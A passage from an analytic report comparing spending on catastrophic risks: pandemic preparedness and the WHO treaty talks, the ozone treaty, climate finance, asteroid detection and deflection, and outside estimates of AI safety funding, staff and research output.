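Hallett believes that better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, though the inquiry could not say by how much. Britain also entered the pandemic with high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and its hospitals were close to capacity even in normal times. A better risk assessment would not have fixed these problems. Hallett recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios and rehearse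 a pandemic at least every three years. Britain ran a national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

### Fifteen billion dollars a year

In January 2021 the G20, a forum of large economies, asked a High Level Independent Panel, made up mainly of economists and financiers, how the world should pay for pandemic preparedness. *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) called for $15 billion a year in international money over five years, on top of existing aid. The panel considered this an absolute minimum. A new global fund would handle $10 billion of it, for disease surveillance, research, vaccine supply and grants to poorer countries. Governments would also have to spend more at home.

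The panel argued on economic grounds that a pandemic like COVID-19 costs government budgets alone 700 times the proposed yearly increase in international funding. That cost comes to about $10.5 trillion. The ratio falls to 300 when the extra domestic spending is included. REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026), a response to the panel from a research project at the University of Leeds, puts the combined increase at $34 billion or more a year and describes the 300-to-1 ratio as a promised return on investment.

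The ratio compares the cost of one pandemic with one year of spending, so it isn't a rate of return. Governments would have to spend the money every year, and it would prevent only some of the damage. If a pandemic this costly strikes once in 50 years, its average yearly cost is six times the proposed spending, so the spending pays for itself if it prevents at least a sixth of the expected damage. If such a pandemic strikes once in ten years, preventing a thirtieth is enough. The panel thought another pandemic within a decade was very likely but did not know how bad it would be. Counting lives as well as budgets would lower both thresholds considerably. The proposal therefore looks worthwhile under most assumptions, but that depends on how much of the damage it would prevent, which nobody has measured.

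Governments created a much smaller fund than the panel wanted. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in November 2022 and makes grants to low- and middle-income countries for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. By June 2026 its 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion in total (Pandemic Fund, 2026). That is roughly 8 percent of the $36 billion or so the fund would have received by then at the panel's target of $10 billion a year.

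The fund reports a larger figure, a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but only $1.4 billion of this is its own grants. Development banks and other international partners supplied $6.1 billion, and the countries themselves $4 billion. The fund says its grants unlocked this other money. That is probably true of some of it, but a government may have planned to build a laboratory anyway.

In the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), the governing board put demand for grants at more than six times the money available, so a lack of good applications does not explain the small total. *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan* (Ravelo, 2024) reported that applicants requested over $4.5 billion in the second round alone. A sceptic could answer that countries will always ask for free money. The applications show that projects exist, but not that they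 would work.

There is a little evidence on results. Public health agencies use a standard called 7-1-7, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more and complete its first response within another seven. The fund's projects tracked 31 outbreaks against this standard and met it in 52 percent, up from 14 percent in the fund's previous progress report. The number of outbreaks is small and the projects report their own performance. Still, the speed of a response is a closer measure of preparedness than a count of dollars or trained staff.

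The G20 panel met again in 2025 and found the world still dangerously underprepared, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20*.

### An agreement nobody can sign yet

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share dangerous germs in return for the products that companies make from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, so 19 months later it is not yet binding on any country.

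Under the planned system, a country that finds a germ with pandemic potential would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, it would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Poorer countries remember how long they waited for COVID-19 vaccines and want enforceable contracts with the companies that use the data. Richer countries want researchers to be able to use sequences anonymously. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, anonymous access would make it impossible to tell which company owed a share of its vaccines to whom. The case for open access is speed, because a contract that delays a laboratory by even a week does serious harm at the start of an outbreak. But a country that expects nothing in return may not share its samples.

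Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and the Brazilian co-chair said it had made significant progress on access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, before WHO's assembly considers the annex in May 2027. The United States, home to many of the companies that would have to share their products, left WHO in January 2026.

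Other legal changes have moved faster. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks, took effect in September 2025. In February 2026, WHO answered "yes and no" to whether the world was better prepared than six years earlier, according to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* (2026). WHO cited these amendments and the spread of genetic sequencing as progress, but called that progress fragile and uneven.

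### Cuts and new pledges

Preparedness budgets leave out much of what determines whether a country can detect an outbreak. Staff at a clinic that tests for tuberculosis can also notice an unfamiliar pneumonia, and a health worker on an HIV programme can trace contacts during an outbreak. Cuts to ordinary health aid therefore weaken preparedness too.

Those cuts have been large. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion for 2026 to 2028. By January 2026 it had pledges of $11.85 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026). The United States lowered its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, and Japan cut its own by more than half. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) has also closed, and the Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness*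 (2025) cited an estimate that losing its money would cost 23 economies at least 1 percent of national income. The Pandemic Fund is also vulnerable, since about $700 million of the roughly $2 billion it had raised by the end of 2024 came from the United States.

WHO also had to shrink, and in May 2025 its members approved a $4.2 billion budget for the next two years, about a fifth below the original proposal. At the same meeting they agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 percent, which should make its income more dependable, since WHO relies heavily on voluntary donations.

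Donors are still pledging some money. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reports several large health pledges made around the General Assembly in September 2026. Britain promised up to £100 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, and £78 million for the response to Ebola in Africa (Newsroom America, 2026). It had also reduced its pledge to the Global Fund. This is close to the pattern the monitoring board described in 2019, in which donors gave new money for the outbreak in the news and less for the clinics where the next one might be detected. The leaders' draft declaration for a pandemic meeting that same week described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026).

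### The American law of 2022

COVID-19 also led some legislators to think about catastrophes in general. In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with bipartisan support. It told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The law avoids two faults of ordinary risk registers, which use much shorter horizons and leave out events that have never happened. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) points out that the law's definition of existential risk covers only human extinction, which makes it narrower than Ord's.

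The department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) examined six dangers: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. They judged that, mainly because of human activity, the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

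Besides an assessment, the law requires a strategy for keeping civilians safe after a catastrophe, an exercise to test that strategy and recommendations to Congress. No strategy or exercise appears to have been made public, although agencies may have done some of the work privately. FEMA has meanwhile lost many of its staff. Even so, the United States went further than most countries. No government had a systematic effort to understand global catastrophic risk as of late 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*.

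### The vaccine as counter-evidence

The response to COVID-19 partly succeeded, and the best evidence is the development of vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Volunteers received the first doses of an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence appeared. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Estimates of the lives the vaccines saved range from about 2.5 million over four years to nearly 20 million in the first year alone.

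The speed depended on work scientists had begun long before. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that the immune system would not attack it. Other researchers spent years developing the tiny fat droplets that carry the RNA into cells, and a drug that used them won approval in 2018. After the MERS outbreaks, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and their university partners worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Several COVID-19 vaccines, including Pfizer's and Moderna's, used that design. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used a different technology, which its inventors had already tried against MERS with money from CEPI.

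The US government spent about $340 million on the research behind the messenger RNA vaccines before 2020, and then more than $31 billion on developing, making and buying them. Much of the early work did not appear in any budget as pandemic preparedness, because Karikó and Weissman had other diseases in mind. A count of money labelled as preparedness would therefore have missed some of the most valuable preparation.

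Part of the COVID-19 vaccines' success was luck. Scientists had studied coronaviruses closely since SARS appeared in 2002, and the spike protein turned out to be an easy target, whereas four decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine. Emergency money mattered as much as the science, because governments paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The vaccines still arrived too late for the people who died in 2020, when the main defences were testing, tracing and isolation.

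The United States thus had one of the best vaccine programmes in the world and one of the higher death rates among rich countries. It has since pulled back from the technology. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, more than the government had spent on the research before the pandemic. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. They are less effective against mild infections than against severe illness, but they saved lives by preventing severe illness.

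## Better-funded risks: ozone loss, climate change and asteroids

The claim that humanity underprepares for catastrophe has large exceptions. Governments have almost eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the United States pays for a careful search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. Climate change receives about $2 trillion a year, though that is still far below most estimates of what is needed.

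### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts, and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone.

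Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are stable and hardly poisonous. The same stability lets them survive for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction ties it up.

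The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap replacements already existed, but the use of CFCs in refrigeration and foam kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s, a larger loss than anyone had predicted.

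Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month, and they found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rising where ozone fell. The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. Members tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. A large majority of members can speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone, whereas one objection can stop a reform of the Biological Weapons Convention.

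### Why countries joined

The treaty gave countries a financial reason to join by restricting members' trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling CFCs to them, and then stop importing refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals from them. A company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country. Each country that joined also left the remaining non-members with a smaller market.

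Trade rules alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. China and India were planning to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and neither joined at first. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. They gave rich and poor countries equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund received between $4 billion and $5 billion in its first three decades, or about $150 million a year.

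Substitutes for CFCs made the treaty affordable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work as the negotiations advanced, supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. This order of events suggests that the threat of regulation did much to produce the substitutes, and that the treaty did not succeed merely because the industry already had something else to sell.

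Some of these substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2016 amendment requires countries to phase them down, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, reports that 164 parties have ratified it. The WMO expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

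National self-interest helped too. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had cut its CFCs, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. So, unlike in the example of Risk B, paying for the cuts made sense for a government that counted only its own citizens, even if no other country paid and the estimate of the benefits was ten times too high.

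Cheating is also easier to detect than with biological weapons, because a CFC factory releases gas that instruments can measure hundreds of kilometres away, while a secret weapons laboratory may release nothing. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

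### A slow recovery

The treaty has eliminated more than 99 percent of the substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the gases already in the air last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

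The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, if current policies remain in place. The next one is due on 31 December 2026, according to NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles, because an unusually strong polar vortex prolonged the chemical destruction. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) quotes an estimate by Paul Newman, a veteran of NASA's ozone research, that the same weather would have made the hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

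A fairer test is what would have happened without the treaty. In a simulation published by Newman and others in 2009, CFC production grew by 3 percent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and governments might well have acted later as skin cancer rates rose. Even so, the treaty prevented a very large harm for a modest sum.

### Climate change: two trillion dollars, and not enough

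Climate change receives substantial funding. Investment in cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world, as tracked by the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025 (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, 2026). UN Climate Change found a similar average of $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). This is nearly 2 percent of world economic output, about twice the share that Ord suggested as a long-term target for all existential risks together.

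Abraham and colleagues count spending far more generously than Ord does. They include the full price of a solar farm or an electric car, whatever the buyer's reason for choosing it. Households supplied about $330 billion in 2024, including $111 billion for electric cars, and many of the car buyers presumably wanted a car that was cheaper to run. Grants came to $134 billion, less than 7 percent of the total. The total is a fair measure of effort on climate change, because a solar panel reduces emissions just as much when its owner only wants a lower bill. But it is a poor measure of how much people will give up for safety, so it isn't directly comparable with the budget of an arms-control office.

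Even this generous total falls well short of the estimated need. Abraham and colleagues put the investment needed to cut emissions at an average of $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030, about four times the $1.9 trillion invested in 2024. The lowest estimate they found for the early 2030s is $6.2 trillion a year. Investment would reach that level by 2033 if it kept growing at about 15 percent a year, its average rate since 2019. But total climate finance grew by only about 2.5 percent in 2025, and at that pace investment in cutting emissions would not reach $6.2 trillion a year until the early 2070s.

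The $7.8 trillion, however, is the cost of keeping warming to 1.5 °C at the end of the century, and a 2 °C goal would cost less. Much of the money would also replace investment that companies would otherwise make in coal, oil and gas, so the extra cost to society is smaller than the total. A flat budget also buys more clean power each year because prices are falling. Electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010.

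Governments are nevertheless missing the target they set in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which was to hold warming well below 2 °C. Since then, UN projections of warming under current policies have fallen from between 3 and 4 °C to a little under 3 °C, so the effort has probably reduced the danger a good deal. Current national pledges would cut emissions by only about 6 percent by 2035, according to Climate Solutions News.

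Climate spending is also badly distributed. Nearly 95 percent of the spending to cut emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, where clean technology often pays for itself. Industry, which includes steel and cement, received $29 billion in 2024. The least developed countries received $36 billion, under 2 percent of the total, and adaptation projects worldwide received $64 billion.

Poorer countries depend heavily on public money from abroad, and here climate finance looks much more like pandemic preparedness. Official statistics credit rich countries with $101.6 billion in public climate finance for 2024, but Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, traced only $60.4 billion in payments. Part of the difference may be timing, since a government can commit money in one year and pay it out over several. The outlook is worse, because new pledges of public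 money for developing countries fell by more than 70 percent in 2026, according to Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*.

Like the invented Risk B, climate change has a large budget that is still too small. The size of that budget affects where an extra dollar is likely to do the most good. A field with a few dozen workers may still have good, cheap projects that no one has tried. In climate work, investors have already taken most of the easy opportunities in solar power, so a donor with $10 million would have to look for something they have passed over, such as a cleaner way to make cement.

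### The search for asteroids

An asteroid about a kilometre across could do serious harm worldwide, mainly because the dust and soot it threw up would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 1998, at the urging of Congress, NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least that large within ten years. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose path brings it close to the Earth's orbit. NASA met that goal only slightly late, and astronomers have now found about 95 percent of the estimated 900 or so. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

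Ord estimates that this search lowered the chance of an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide hitting Earth in the next century from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 120,000. The estimate fell because the asteroids astronomers found turned out to be harmless, not because any were deflected. If one had been dangerous, its discovery would have given people decades to respond.

In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder task, to find 90 percent of the objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. One of these could destroy a city or a small country but would not threaten humanity. NASA missed the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found only about 45 percent of these objects. In the 2000s the agency spent about $4 million a year on the search, too little to pay for the space telescope it needed.

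That telescope, NEO Surveyor, is under construction, with a launch planned for 2027. It will detect asteroids by their heat instead of by reflected sunlight, so it should find dark ones that ordinary telescopes miss.

The NEO Surveyor telescope takes up most of the planetary-defence budget. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, of which $255.7 million was for the telescope. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent but requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, slightly more than in 2024. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope alone $300 million. If the rest of the programme received the $38 million that NASA requested, the total for 2026 was about $338 million.

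Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, as Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. A House committee has approved at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. NASA planned for planetary defence funding to fall to about $81 million in 2028, by which time it would have paid most of the construction bills.

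### A test of deflection

Finding a dangerous asteroid is of limited use if nobody can move it. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that posed no danger. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The crash shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. A change of 73 seconds would have counted as success.

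Debris flying backwards off the surface pushed Dimorphos harder than the spacecraft did. The total push was about 3.6 times the spacecraft's momentum, though that estimate depends on the asteroid's density, which scientists know only roughly. A solid rock asteroid might throw off less debris and move less.

The test also showed that deflecting an asteroid depends heavily on early warning. The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change along an asteroid's path around the Sun would shift its position by very roughly 250 kilometres for each year of warning, so one such strike would take about 25 years to move it by the radius of the Earth. Heavier spacecraft, or more of them, would need less warning. However, an asteroid a kilometre wide would weigh about 300 times as much as Dimorphos and might require a nuclear explosive, which nobody has tried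 using to deflect an asteroid.

### Dollars per unit of risk

Dividing a budget by the estimated size of a risk gives a crude measure of how much attention the risk receives. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century, a small part of his already small estimate for natural risks. The table compares American spending on planetary defence and biodefence, with the biodefence figure rounded down to $1 billion a year. The last two rows use median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

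| Risk and source of estimate | Chance | Chances in a million | Yearly budget | Budget per chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $338 million | $338 million |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) | 1 in 30 | 33,333 | $1 billion | $30,000 |
| Engineered pandemics (experts) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Engineered pandemics (superforecasters) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

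On Ord's figures, asteroids receive about 11,000 times as much money per unit of risk as engineered pandemics. On the superforecasters' figure, they receive only 34 times as much. The size of the disparity therefore depends mostly on whose guess one believes, but its direction is more certain. With the asteroid estimate fixed, biodefence would receive more per unit of risk only if the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic were below about 1 in 340,000.

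The asteroid estimate could also be wrong. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for all natural risks together, planetary defence would receive about $3.4 million for each chance in a million, a third of what biodefence receives on the superforecasters' estimate. A risk that high is hard to reconcile with what astronomers have found. The main remaining uncertainty is about comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers may detect only months or a few years before impact.

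Both budgets also pay for protection against smaller disasters, such as an asteroid that destroys one city or an anthrax attack, so neither is purely spending on human survival. The ratio also doesn't measure what an extra dollar would achieve. A telescope costing a few hundred million dollars a year for a few years will settle most of what is still unknown about large asteroids, but the same money can't buy a comparable answer about engineered viruses. The comparison is a good reason to look harder for useful work on engineered pandemics, but not a reason to cancel the telescope.

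### Features of the successes

Ozone protection and the asteroid search shared several advantages. One of them takes a different form for asteroids, because nobody produces them and so there is no industry to object. Efforts against climate change have only some of these advantages.

| Feature | Ozone loss | Asteroids | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Instruments record ozone and the gases that destroy it | Telescopes find objects and astronomers calculate their orbits | Scientists measure emissions and temperature closely |
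| Identified remedy | Substitute chemicals | Early detection, then deflection | Mature for electricity and cars, much less so for cement and steel |
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | None | Almost every business and household |
| Affordable cost | About $150 million a year through the Multilateral Fund, plus the cost of conversion in rich countries | About $338 million in the United States in 2026 | Trillions of dollars a year in investment |
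| Responsible agency | A UN secretariat, and ozone offices in national governments | NASA, under a mandate from Congress | A UN secretariat that cannot enforce national pledges |

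## Outside estimates of AI safety money, people and papers

Unlike NASA's search for asteroids, AI safety has no line of its own in the American budget, so researchers estimate its size from grant databases, staff lists and published papers, and compare it with what technology companies spend on AI. By one comparison, donors will give AI safety about $1 in 2026 for every $400 that four large companies invest in data centres and other long-lived assets. The ratio could be closer to 1 to 10 if safety work is counted more broadly and compared only with research.

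### The first estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, spent about $40 million on it in 2019. Ord thought that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020.

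These figures don't form a consistent series, because the 2019 estimate covers one movement and relies on the grants database of one donor, Open Philanthropy, and Ord's range is wide enough to include either growth or decline. All of them indicate that the field was very small. Even the top of Ord's range is less than a fifth of what NASA's asteroid telescope received in 2024.

Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the field several times, made a more detailed count. He defined AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and left out work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. He added up the grants in the main donors' public lists. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and $4 million from the Long-Term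 Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals.

Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so McAleese subtracted those transfers to avoid counting them twice. Large grants can also distort annual totals. An $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre is listed in full under 2021, although the centre had five years to spend it.

### Valuing the companies' safety teams

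AI companies fund their own safety research, so this spending doesn't appear in lists of grants. McAleese estimated what it would cost a charity to run the same teams. He multiplied the number of safety staff by their typical salary, then by about two to cover taxes, benefits, offices and other expenses.

| Company | Safety staff | Yearly cost per person | Estimated value of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
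| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture, a small London company | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

His central estimate for the four together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding the grants, along with about $11 million for universities and a few million from individuals, gives a total of roughly $125 million for 2023.

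The multiplier of two is the weakest part of the method. McAleese took it from the tax returns of two charities. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly mathematical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which experiments on AI models. Using Redwood's figure would raise the estimate from $32 million to about $53 million.

Even Redwood's figure may be too low for a company that trains the largest models, because neither charity had access to computing power on that scale. If a team of 20 rented 1,000 advanced AI chips at $2 an hour each and ran them all year, the chips alone would cost $17.5 million. Under McAleese's method, the estimated cost of the whole team, chips included, would be only $12 million. He recognised the problem and called his estimate conservative. Outsiders can't easily correct the estimate, since few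 companies publish how much computing power their safety teams use.

### Eleven hundred people

Staff counts avoid the problem of pricing compute. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers. By September 2025 he put the number at about 1,100. About 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying how they work internally, and 500 worked on policy, law and advocacy. The technical workforce had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010.

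He searched the web and used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many of their staff worked on AI safety. His list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It includes Apart Research twice. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he had counted there worked on the relevant risks. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten he had listed.

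The bigger omission is probably people who work on safety at organisations without "safety" in their description. A professor who spends half the week preventing models from deceiving users and half making them faster would not be counted. McAleese accepted this criticism and agreed that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations. His total of 1,100 is therefore a fair measure of the specialised field but probably too low for everyone doing safety work. Only 90 of the technical workers he counted were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

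### Two percent of papers, or eight

Counting published papers captures some of the work that lists of organisations miss. The best-known estimate comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research. Its first result, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, was that safety accounted for 2 percent of AI research.

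The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of AI research even under a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns. The Observatory wrote its own definition because AI safety has no authoritative journal or standard category, then trained a machine-learning model to find matching articles in a database of hundreds of millions. The yearly number of safety articles more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too. The model makes mistakes, and it covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, which leaves out much Chinese work.

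A newer edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. In it, 11,829 articles have an American author, 21 percent of the total, so the world total is about 56,000. The same calculation for the Observatory's page on AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3 percent.

That is weak evidence of a rise from 2 percent. The number of American safety articles fell from about 13,500 in the previous edition to 11,829, although the field was growing and both editions cover six years. The Emerging Technology Observatory had probably changed its data or its method. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better records of authors' employers and a revised classification of research fields. Nearly 200,000 of the articles from 2019 to 2024 applied AI to medicine, more than three times as many as dealt with safety.

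Safety has a larger share of the papers at leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that three of the top machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with separate classes for safety, fairness and factual reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent (999 papers) in 2026, though the 2026 figures cover only two of the three conferences.

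Leading conferences probably overstate safety's share of AI research, because they attract researchers who work on the newest models, where safety questions are most pressing. But they also leave out safety work that appears only in reports and blog posts. Safety research is also hard to classify, because some of it makes AI both safer and more capable. About a fifth of the safety papers are about training models to behave as people intend, which also makes chatbots easier to sell. Without those papers, safety's share over the whole period would fall from 4.2 to 3.4 percent. Neither figure measures spending, since a theorist's paper may cost almost nothing beyond a salary, while an experiment on a large model may cost millions.

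### Nearly two billion dollars in 2026

Donations to AI safety have grown so quickly that the early estimates are badly out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects, lists the main donors and what they are likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
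| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
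| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total is more than twice Ord's upper limit for spending on all existential risks in 2018, but about one-thirtieth of ice cream sales that year.

The two totals count some money twice. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and also supplied $29 million of this year's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several of the 2026 figures are targets, and Longview's figure comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. However, the table omits some donors and any grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish.

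Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grants reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical research, security and training new people. The 2025 figure is less than Manifund's $409 million, which includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

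In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million. It recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by the scientist Geoffrey Irving. Recipients will often spend the committed money over several years. Redwood Research, for example, has two years to spend more than $70 million, and the research group Epoch AI has three years to spend $68 million. Actual safety spending in 2026 will therefore be lower than the total in the table.

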